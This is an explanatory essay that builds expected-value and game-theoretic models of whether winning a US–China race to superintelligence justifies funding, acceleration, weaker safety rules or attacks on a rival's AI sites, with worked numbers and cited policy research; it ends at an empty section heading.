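# How to estimate whether winning an AI race is worth enough to change a government's behaviour

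## What it means for an incentive to be large enough

An AI race is a competition between states, or the companies based in them, to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The term nearly always refers to competition between the United States and China. The goal is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, or superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant cognitive work.

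Researchers have not agreed on the exact boundary of either AGI or superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), defines superintelligence almost exactly as above, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the US research institute RAND, said in the podcast *AGI Rideout* (RAND, 2026) that he and his co-author were not particularly attached to a specific definition of AGI. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters more than the exact definition of each. Superintelligence is the higher bar, so it is no more likely than AGI to arrive by a given date, but its first owner could more plausibly dominate everyone else. With AGI, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point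 out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a country might profit by spreading the technology through its economy without having built it first. Several published models use AGI where others use superintelligence, so their numbers need adjusting before they are applied from one to the other.

Officials often say that being first matters a great deal. In October 2026 President Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He may have meant that the United States could easily come second, or that coming second would be very damaging. To act on the remark, a government would need to estimate how likely it is to come second, how damaging that would be, and how much its own conduct could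 change the odds.

### From a claim to a quantity

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive economic and military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and so the United States "must win". He illustrates the advantage with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

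Suppose that all of this is true. It still does not tell a government what to do.

The Gulf War comparison measures only a military margin. A government also cares about prosperity, survival and its own hold on office, so it needs to know how much better first place is than second when all of these are counted. Aschenbrenner treats the difference as nearly total ("we risk it all"). *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), by RAND researchers in Foreign Affairs, argues that leading the AI frontier is "essential but insufficient", because discoveries spread to rivals unless the government turns them into security capabilities first.

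The estimate also needs a probability that AGI will arrive by a given date. Aschenbrenner gives a date of about 2027, with a question mark after it, but no probability. Newer reports have the same gap. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. That is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 50% chance, and the answer in the worked example below changes sign between those two figures.

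Finally, a government chooses between policies, each of which leaves some chance of winning and some chance of losing, so "must win" compares outcomes that no government can choose directly. In the video *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen of RAND describes seven archetypal strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each relies on unresolved assumptions. Aschenbrenner considers one alternative, an international treaty on safety, and calls it "fanciful". His own proposal is more cautious than the slogan suggests, since he wants the United States to have a lead of about two years partly so that it can use some of that time for safety. But he does not estimate how much better this policy would do than the others.

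A "decisive advantage" here means a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), similarly define it as whoever controls the AI being able to use it to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would confer such a lead only if military capability jumped, because rivals can match a gradual improvement, and if the jump undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes a national race, lists questions that remain open even for those who favour one: what the advantage would consist of, how intelligent the system would need to be, and whether a state could use it without violence.

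### Incentives that exist, and incentives that change a choice

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of a prize worth 1, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.5. The net incentive to act is the expected value of acting minus the expected value of not acting, as the government judges both. Governments act on what they believe, so even mistaken expectations can drive a race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to expectations that the winner will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

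These terms let us separate three claims that people often confuse. A government has an incentive to race if racing has any expected benefit for it, which is a very weak condition. It has a strong incentive if that benefit is large. It has an incentive strong enough to change its choice only if the benefit outweighs all the disadvantages of racing and the government would not have raced otherwise. If a government would have invested heavily in AI anyway to help its economy, the prize has not changed its behaviour, however much it talks about winning.

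Even a positive net incentive may not produce the policy. Roussel and colleagues note that, in the usual argument against a moratorium, self-interest is necessary for a policy to be feasible but not necessarily sufficient. States may, for example, lack the means to verify an agreement.

### The basic formula

To accelerate, in what follows, is to speed up AI development at the price of less care about its risks. The net incentive to accelerate is

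net incentive = P(g − c) − k

The table gives the meaning of each term and its starting value in a running example. The values are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

| Term | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| P, arrival probability | The chance that superintelligence arrives within the period the government considers | 50%, then 5% |
| g, racing gain | The rise in the chance of coming first, times the difference in value between first and second place | 0.20 |
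| c, added risk cost | The extra chance of catastrophe, times how bad the catastrophe is | 0.10 |
| k, ordinary cost | What accelerating costs whether or not superintelligence arrives | 0.02 |

We set the value of second place at 0 and first place at 1, and measure every other value as a fraction or multiple of the gap between them. The 0 is only a reference point, so second place can still be worth something. Accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, assuming for now that the rival's behaviour doesn't change, so the racing gain is 0.20 × 1 = 0.20.

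Accelerating also adds a 5% chance of a catastrophe twice as bad as the prize is good, so c = 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The ordinary cost, k = 0.02, covers money, political capital and strained alliances. P multiplies g and c because both depend on superintelligence arriving, but not k, which the government bears even if the effort proves premature.

At P = 50% the net incentive is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.10) − 0.02 = +0.03, or 3% of the value of the prize. At P = 5% it is 0.05 × 0.10 − 0.02 = −0.015. The break-even value of an input is the value at which acting and not acting are equally good. For P it is k / (g − c) = 0.02 / 0.10 = 20%. At 5% the government still has an incentive in the weak sense, since the prize contributes 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 to the case for accelerating, but this is less than the added risk and the ordinary cost, which total 0.025.

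The formula extends a test from the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the paper's model, two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less weight on reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The country is better off accelerating if this gain exceeds c, the harm that the riskier AGI does to both countries. With A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.20, as in the running example.

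This one-shot game has no P and no k, because AGI is certain to arrive and speed costs nothing apart from the risk. Both reappear when Abraham and colleagues let the game run over many rounds, in any of which AGI may or may not arrive, while the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If both countries fix their pace at the start, staying at the baseline is then the best reply to a cautious rival when

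(chance of arrival) × (g − c) < (chance of no arrival) × (interim return lost by accelerating)

with both chances taken per round. The structure is close to that of the basic formula. The difference is that the interim loss counts only if AGI does not arrive in the round, whereas the basic formula charges k whether or not superintelligence arrives. Their version also makes it easy to see that k can be negative. If faster development earns more along the way, a government may accelerate with no thought of the finishing line, and the prize then explains less of its behaviour than it seems to.

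The term c raises two difficulties. The first is what "twice as bad" measures. In the running example it measures the whole loss relative to where the government would otherwise have stood, so the 2 already includes the loss of the prize if the catastrophe destroys it. Roussel and colleagues also set a safe win at 1 and let the catastrophe be larger, but in their model a winner either enjoys the prize or suffers the catastrophe, so the lost prize is counted in addition to the catastrophe. With that method, and with no risk at the ordinary pace, the same inputs make accelerating worth 0.95 × 0.70 − 0.05 × 2 − 0.50 = 0.065 if superintelligence arrives, compared with 0.10 under the simpler formula. The break-even P rises from 20% to about 31%.

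The other difficulty is estimating how much acceleration adds to the chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk for a state that races and none for a state that pauses completely. Those options are further apart than accelerating and carrying on as before, so their 15% does not contradict the 5% used here. Still, a government that thought acceleration alone added 15 percentage points, at the same severity, would face c = 0.30, which is more than g. No value of P could then make accelerating worthwhile. News that superintelligence was close would raise P, which would weaken the case for accelerating because the loss would exceed the gain.

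### A threshold for each behaviour

Accelerating is only one way a government might change its behaviour because of the prize. The possible changes below run roughly from minor to drastic.

More funding for research, chips and power comes first. It is easy to reverse and need not commit the government to racing. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND advises the US government to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows which path AI development will take.

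Weaker safety rules cost the government almost no money, so nearly all of their downside is in c. US officials face this choice now. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the force's charter calls for addressing AI threats without overregulation. Clayton has rejected a pause on more advanced models.

A state-run project is a much larger commitment. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But at the end of that year, Katzke and Futerman judged that such thinking had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy.

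The next behaviour to consider is refusing a treaty, or signing one and cheating. A government may need less incentive to cheat as the race nears its end. Sytsma and Moon, in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, find that verification becomes less effective once rivals believe AGI is imminent, because little time remains to punish a cheater.

Sabotage of a rival's AI projects is a hostile act short of open war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a single-round game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although mutual cooperation would yield the highest economic growth.

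The most extreme step a government might take is an armed attack. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that launches a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, using cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hopes to contain the war that follows.

The same formula applies to each of these, with that behaviour in place of accelerating, but the inputs differ. Abraham and colleagues include great-power instability in the shared risk cost, which countries bear only when AGI arrives. A strike meant to prevent a rival's superintelligence would come before then, as would the retaliation, so that danger belongs in k, which a low P does not reduce. It also affects plain acceleration, since a country that accelerates may provoke such a strike. A 1% chance of a war of severity 2 would add 0.02 to k, doubling it and raising the break-even P in the running example from 20% to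 40%.

Two more sets of illustrative figures show how much the thresholds can differ. In the funding row, extra money adds four percentage points to the chance of coming first and half a point to the chance of catastrophe. In the attack row, an attack adds thirty points to the chance of coming first and no risk from the technology itself, but carries a 10% chance of a war of severity 2.

| Behaviour | g | c | k | Break-even P | Net incentive at P = 50% |
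|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More funding | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 10% | +0.012 |
| Accelerating | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 20% | +0.03 |
| Attack on a rival's AI sites | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 67% | −0.05 |

The attack has the largest racing gain of the three and the highest threshold. Each break-even value compares the behaviour with doing nothing new, but a government has other options. If it can choose only one of the three, more funding remains the best choice until P reaches about 24%, although accelerating beats inaction at 20%. Attack beats inaction above 67% but beats accelerating only above 90%. An estimate that a drastic step is "worth it" can therefore be correct without showing that the government will take that step, because a less drastic one may be worth more.

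### Whose incentive, and which transfer of power

So far the formula has assumed a single decision-maker who weighs the whole period, bears all the downsides and is still in power to collect the prize. Most published models make a similar simplification. Katzke and Futerman treat states as rational actors that put their own survival first. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as one player, which they list as a limit of their model. In the United States, they note, the ruling party is also trying to keep the presidency, which is contested every four years, and its short-term decisions may contradict what would be rational for the nation in the long run.

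A decision-maker who may not stay in office has to ask whether superintelligence will arrive before a transfer of power. "Transfer of power" has two meanings, which affect the incentive differently.

A handover of office, in which the present government or leader loses power to a domestic successor, tends to weaken the incentive. A leader who expects to leave in two years may see a superintelligence that arrives in five as someone else's achievement, yet would have to spend money and political capital on it during the present term. How much the incentive weakens depends on how much the leader cares about what the country wins after the handover.

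A power shift between states is a change in relative strength that lets one state overtake another. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, addresses this kind of shift by examining how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence through AGI. Unlike a change of leader, a power shift between states has no constitutionally set date, and the same leader may hold office before and after it. A government that fears being overtaken expects its position to worsen while it waits, which makes inaction less attractive and increases the net incentive to act. A president with two years left in office and a rival state close behind has to consider both the end of the term and the risk of being overtaken.

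## What a government stands to gain from winning

The running example set the gap between first and second place at 1 without specifying what the gap consists of. Officials tend to assume it is very large. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the growth of industrialising nations pulled away from everyone else's, and presents the administration's policies as groundwork for "American AI dominance". Aschenbrenner adds military supremacy to the possible gains. These are the best outcomes a country could get from coming first. To estimate its incentive, a government needs the expected benefit of coming first, which is smaller because it averages over the cases in which first place matters enormously and those in which it hardly matters.

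### From first place to a usable advantage

Call the best case the full prize. The country builds superintelligence first, gains a decisive advantage, and uses it to get the world it wants. The expected share of the full prize is the product of

- the chance that first place is decisive,
- the chance that the advantage lasts until the country can use it, if it is decisive,
- the chance that the government uses it, if it is decisive and lasts, and
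- the fraction of the full prize that using it brings.

Suppose a government thinks each step is about as likely to succeed as to fail, with illustrative probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If use brings everything the government hoped for, it should expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, or about a tenth, of the benefit claimed in the slogan.

Each factor should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Suppose the last stretch of AI progress is equally likely to be explosive or gradual. If it is explosive, first place has a 90% chance of being decisive and a lead has a 90% chance of lasting. If it is gradual, both chances are 10%. The overall chance of each is then 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But explosive progress tends to produce both together, so the actual chance of a lead that is both decisive and lasting is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01, or 41%. The correct second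 factor, the chance that a lead lasts if first place is decisive, is therefore 0.41 / 0.5 = 82%.

Dependence between the factors can also lower their product. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would make a large lead more likely, but *Against racing to AGI* points out that it would also make it more likely that nobody controls the leading system, in which case the leading country would have no advantage to use. The first factor should include only the risk of losing control that exists at the ordinary pace of development, because c already covers the risk that accelerating adds.

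In the 90% of cases where first place doesn't bring dominance, it may still bring earlier growth, better defences and a stronger negotiating position. If these advantages are worth an average of 0.2 of the full prize, and second place is still worth 0, the gap between first and second is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.28. On these numbers, nearly two thirds of the gap comes from ordinary advantages rather than dominance.

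Suppose a government chose the running example's inputs with the full prize in mind. If the gap is only 0.28 of that prize, a 20-point rise in the chance of coming first is worth 0.056 instead of 0.20. The expected loss from added risk stays at 0.10, because a smaller prize doesn't make a catastrophe any milder. Accelerating is then a net loss at any arrival probability. At P = 50%, the gap would have to be 0.70 of the full prize for accelerating to break even. The example's result of +0.03 holds only if the gap it sets to 1 already includes all these discounts and a catastrophe is twice as bad as that smaller gap.

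### Whether first place is decisive

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner bases his case on the speed of research. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expects this progress to defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces in advance, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He also thinks automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow this progress, but argues that a billion superintelligent scientists would not need godlike inventions to win.

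Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, considers whether the leader in AI could also gain a decisive advantage peacefully, through its economy alone. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. After AGI, however, growth rates might keep rising, and if they did so for long enough, the leader could end up with more than 99% of world output. Setting aside any lead in AI, Forethought finds that a country would need to start with more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade with everyone else and still outgrow them.

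Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly pass that mark because of its AI lead. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* cites Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Only a country that starts with a share below 12.5% can achieve an eightfold rise, so the precedent shows how far shares can move but can't be used to estimate how much a large country's share would grow. Forethought also concludes that the leader would outgrow the world only if it tried hard to, so even this route requires a government willing to use its lead.

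Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. They divide AI progress into capability levels and argue that anyone who expects first place to be decisive must think some level N gives dominance over a rival at level N − 1. Dominance may instead require a gap more like level 30 against level 15, in which case arriving first achieves little unless the runner-up is far behind. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who argue from earlier general-purpose technologies that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, slow progress in robotics would limit how quickly intelligence could be turned into power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the value of racing against a restrained rival from 4 to 3 in their payoff table, the same value as mutual restraint. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the cut doesn't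 estimate how much value is lost.

History offers another reason for doubt. Mateusz, who wrote *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and, in his judgement, still failed in its political aims. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. (The outside world has little to gain there, as he admits, so the comparison is loose.)

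Aschenbrenner and Mateusz both use Iraq as an example, but they refer to different wars. Aschenbrenner uses the war of 1991, when the aim was to destroy an army in the field, and Mateusz uses the later war, when the aim was to change how the country was governed. A lead large enough to destroy an army may be far too small to change how a country is governed. So a government has to decide what the full prize is before it estimates the chance of winning it. If it wants only to disarm a rival, it needs a smaller lead, but the prize is also smaller. Combining the value of remaking the world with the probability of winning a battle would overstate the incentive, perhaps by a lot.

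### Whether the lead lasts long enough

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of a race what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year or two before China. The Chinese government would then know that AGI is possible and something about how to build it, and would have every reason to hurry. Gwern's candidates include mass hacking of Chinese AI projects, air strikes, selling China a licence, and simply enjoying growth above 10% until China builds its own AGI. He argues that asking the AGIs for ideas doesn't help if the only plans they could carry out are ones the government has already ruled out.

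How quickly the year runs out depends on how fast knowledge spreads. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this by letting a follower close a fixed fraction δ of the gap every month, on top of whatever its own research achieves. If r is the amount by which the leader's own research outpaces the follower's in a month, the gap G changes each month by

r − δG

If δ is 5%, for example, and the leader's research only matches the follower's (r = 0), half the gap is gone in about 14 months. If r stays positive and constant, the gap settles at r/δ, which is twenty times the monthly difference. The leader pulls away indefinitely only if r keeps growing, as it might in an intelligence explosion. The model's baseline stops when the first country reaches the final milestone, on the assumption that this removes the danger for both countries, for instance through a defensive intervention. To value first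 place, a government would also have to estimate what happens after that point, which is harder.

Evidence from recent years suggests that δ has been large. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that moving fast secures a permanent lead, reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over 2024, the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. These figures are old by the standards of the field. They may also exaggerate how much China caught up, because scores bunch together as good models approach full marks, and a small gap in points can still represent many months of work.

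The follower's own research matters too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Theft could also let a rival copy the finished model instead of closing the gap step by step. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Aschenbrenner also takes this risk seriously, although his conclusion might suggest otherwise. He expects China to steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities unless the laboratories tighten security very soon.

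Both r and δ could change once AI does the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible phase change, after which the leader can hold or widen its advantage indefinitely. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would be harder to steal, because there is nobody to bribe or recruit when no human knows the important ones, and a more advanced AI should be better at keeping out a less advanced one. This seems a fair reason to expect leaks to slow down, though only after the vulnerable period in which people still run the laboratories.

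The lead must also last longer than it takes to turn it into something usable. If an advantage depends on robot factories that take three years to build, a two-year lead in software gives the rival time to respond. Superhuman hacking would need no factories, which is partly why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough. The 0.5 in the example therefore averages over quite different weapons, some of which would be ready almost at once.

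### Whether the winner would use it

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It had used two of them, and its relations with Moscow were getting worse. Yet it did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to abandon its own bomb program.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that one option Americans discussed was to build up the nuclear arsenal, threaten an attack and carry it out if necessary. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war, meaning a strike on an enemy that seemed to threaten the country with strategic air attack, became widespread. President Truman was not opposed to threats as such. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he believed that an American threat of force over Manchuria in the early 1930s would have prevented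 the Second World War.

In explaining why the United States never launched a preventive war, Gentile stresses that it would have meant attacking first, against a powerful American ideal of never doing so, and that even its supporters therefore spoke cryptically. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, similarly describes a view of the bomb as a weapon for aggressors and surprise attacks, and so at odds with American constitutional and military practice. *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?* (Burr and Kimball, 2015) finds a number of cases since 1945 in which constraints against first use held decision-makers back, despite much risky bluster. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", puts more weight on the consequences of war. He argues in *Superintelligence* that the United States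 could have made itself the sole world power, but that a nuclear war of conquest would have done too much moral, economic, political and human damage.

Two further explanations have less to do with conscience. First, *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, from the same history, argues that the monopoly let the United States avoid hard choices, because threats looked manageable without much effort. Second, the advantage was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had few bombs, limited means of delivering them and no settled doctrine for their use, while the Soviet Union had very large conventional forces.

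Each explanation implies something different about superintelligence. If norms and expected losses held the Americans back, a future winner might also hesitate, unless its weapons were much less bloody. Aschenbrenner imagines such weapons, and he thinks it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power". If the Americans held back because they felt secure, a winner becomes less likely to use its advantage as its lead becomes more secure, and it might let the period of its greatest advantage pass because nothing forces it to decide. But if the American arsenal was too weak, the monopoly was never a decisive advantage. The episode would then be a reason to lower the estimated probability that finishing first is decisive, but it would be almost no evidence about a winner's willingness to use its advantage. Lowering both estimates because of this episode would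 discount the value of winning twice for the same fact.

The early American nuclear arsenal was weak, so 1945–49 is a poor test of restraint. Even if counted in full, it is only one case. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no uses in one opportunity, it gives a one in three chance of use, close to the 0.4 in the example. The monopoly still had value without being used, since Soviet leaders feared it during the Berlin crisis of 1948. That kind of advantage belongs among the ordinary benefits of first place.

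### What second place is worth

A government that wins an AI race also stops its rival from winning, and the rival may be less restrained in using the advantage. Mateusz omits this benefit when concluding that racing for an advantage is pointless if the United States would never use it.

The loser of an AI race may also benefit from the winner's technology. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the loser receives a positive payoff from adopting the AGI that the winner has built. They also mention a possible second-mover advantage, in which the follower benefits from the leader's efforts. If that benefit were large enough, second place would be worth more than first and the racing gain would be negative. Roussel and colleagues represent the gap between winning and losing as a single number, the winner's advantage W, which runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W.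 Spill-overs from the winner's technology lower W, while hostility between the two countries and a quick conversion of AI into military power raise it. With W = 0.7, a 20-point rise in the chance of winning is worth 0.14, compared with 0.20 when the winner takes everything (W = 1).

Spill-overs can take a very long time. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A close runner-up with its own laboratories and factories should absorb new technology much faster than Mali did. But a government that judges itself by its relative position may count a slow spill-over as a loss, even while its people grow richer.

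At the other extreme, some people speak of defeat as if it were as bad as extinction. In *Part III* of a series on chips that could verify or enforce AI treaties, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give defeat and catastrophe the same value, 0. They admit that this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. However, a ruler who expects the victor to remove the regime might not consider extinction much worse than defeat.

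The choice greatly affects the running example. If a government sees defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, a catastrophe takes away only its chance of coming first. The expected loss from the added risk falls from 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, and the break-even P drops from 20% to about 12%.

In a treaty, a milder view of defeat has the opposite effect and gives a state more reason to cheat. Aarne and Petrie set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and ask when a state would cheat. If a win is worth 1.5, defeat is worth 0, and the resulting race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. If we value defeat at 0.3 instead, that threshold falls to 68%. A state in a working treaty risks defeat only by cheating, so a milder defeat reduces what it stands to lose by cheating. A state already in a race can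 lose whether it goes fast or slow, and for that state a milder defeat makes speed less valuable.

### Money, security and utility

Abraham and colleagues quote an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. That figure overstates the prize in the formula because it is a worldwide total, and much of it would reach a country whether it came first or second. Suppose, for illustration, that the total is $20 trillion and that a country captures 35% of it by coming first and 25% by coming second. First place is then worth an extra $2 trillion a year to the country. If the government collects a quarter of that in taxes, its budget gains $0.5 trillion a year, a fortieth of the worldwide total.

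Money also can't express everything at stake, because there is no market price for not being conquered. Utility avoids this problem by measuring outcomes on a scale based on a decision-maker's preferences between gambles. Suppose a government would accept a 10% risk of subordination for a 90% chance of some benefit, but would refuse any worse odds. The benefit is then one ninth as large as the loss from subordination. Wealth, safety and status can all go on the same scale, though each addition to wealth usually adds less utility than the last.

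The table shows how much this matters for a government that now holds 25 units of a world total of 100. In one column, every unit is worth the same. In the other, each doubling of the government's holding adds the same value and each halving removes that amount, which is a common way to represent diminishing returns.

| Outcome | Resources | Change, each unit equal | Change, each doubling equal |
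|---|---|---|---|
| Subordination | 5 | −20 | −2.3 |
| No winner | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Dominance | 100 | +75 | +2.0 |
| Dominance of a world ten times richer | 1,000 | +975 | +5.3 |

A state gains nearly four times as much from dominance as it loses from subordination if both are counted in units, but the loss is larger if they are counted in doublings. Making the world ten times richer multiplies the gain from dominance by 13 in units and by less than 3 in doublings. The same issue arises when Aarne and Petrie value a win relative to peaceful cooperation. If states valued resources linearly, a win would be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as cooperation, because a state that expects half of everything under cooperation can at most double its holdings by winning, while one that expects a tenth can multiply them by ten. If states mostly wanted to keep what they have, the ratio would be close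 to 1. Aarne and Petrie assume at most 1.5 and warn that their results are quite sensitive to this number.

A government's motive also determines what besides winning would satisfy it. For example, one government might mainly seek dominance while another mainly fears defeat. Both accept the 0.10 chance that first place would lead to their own dominance. Each trusts its rival less than itself and puts the chance that the rival would use a decisive advantage at 0.8, so second place carries a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 chance of subordination. For simplicity, first and second place differ in no other way, and a world in which nobody wins is worth 0.

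| | Seeks dominance | Fears defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Value of own dominance | +1 | +0.2 |
| Value of subordination | −0.2 | −1 |
| Expected value of first place | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Expected value of second place | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Gap between first and second | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Share of the gap secured if nobody wins | 29% | 91% |

Each government has its own scale, so 0.14 and 0.22 can't be meaningfully compared, but the percentages can. The fearful government would get nearly all of what it wants from a stalemate or a reliable mutual halt, and it races mainly because it doubts that either will hold. The government that seeks dominance would give up most of the prize by accepting the same halt. Only the fearful government would be easy to talk out of the race, though the two might sound identical in their speeches about winning.

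## When racing pays more than holding back

The running example assumed that the rival's behaviour doesn't change. But a rival that sees another country speed up may speed up too, or may already have done so because it expected this. A government deciding whether to race therefore has to consider what its rival will do. Game theory is the standard tool for this. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices.

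Three recent models give very different estimates of the point at which racing stops being worthwhile. Much of the difference comes from the definition of holding back, which can mean developing AI more slowly, never building superintelligence, or pausing long enough that whoever finishes first does so safely.

### Racing against a slower pace

The table gives one country's expected payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' one-shot RAND game, using the running example's values. First place is worth A = 1 and second place is worth B = 0. A cautious country has a chance of x = 0.3 of beating one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both bear a risk cost of c = 0.10.

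| Own pace | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B = 0.50 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 0.20 |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 0.60 | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 0.40 |

If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating yields 0.60 instead of 0.50. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too yields 0.40 instead of 0.20. Accelerating is therefore a dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the other side does. Since the rival faces the same payoffs, both accelerate and get 0.40 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had stayed at the baseline.

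This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. Root also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in his model of the United States and China, before he moves on to mutual sabotage.

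The first column contains the test from the basic formula, which is that accelerating against a cautious rival is better than staying at the baseline as long as the racing gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.20, exceeds c. If c is 0.30 instead, accelerating against a cautious rival yields 0.40, less than the 0.50 from staying at the baseline. But against a rival that accelerates, staying at the baseline yields 0 and accelerating yields 0.20, so the best choice is to do whatever the rival does.

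With c = 0.30 the game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both countries stay at the baseline, and in the other, both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. More specifically, it is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate will go after the rabbit.

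If a government believes that its rival will hold back with probability t, holding back is the better choice when t is greater than the racing gain divided by the risk cost, c. With a racing gain of 0.20, the government has to be at least 67% sure of its rival if c = 0.30, but only 20% sure if c = 1. A risk cost slightly above the racing gain therefore makes mutual restraint possible, but both governments would need to be almost certain of each other to choose it. This is why Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

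### What a second racer adds to the risk

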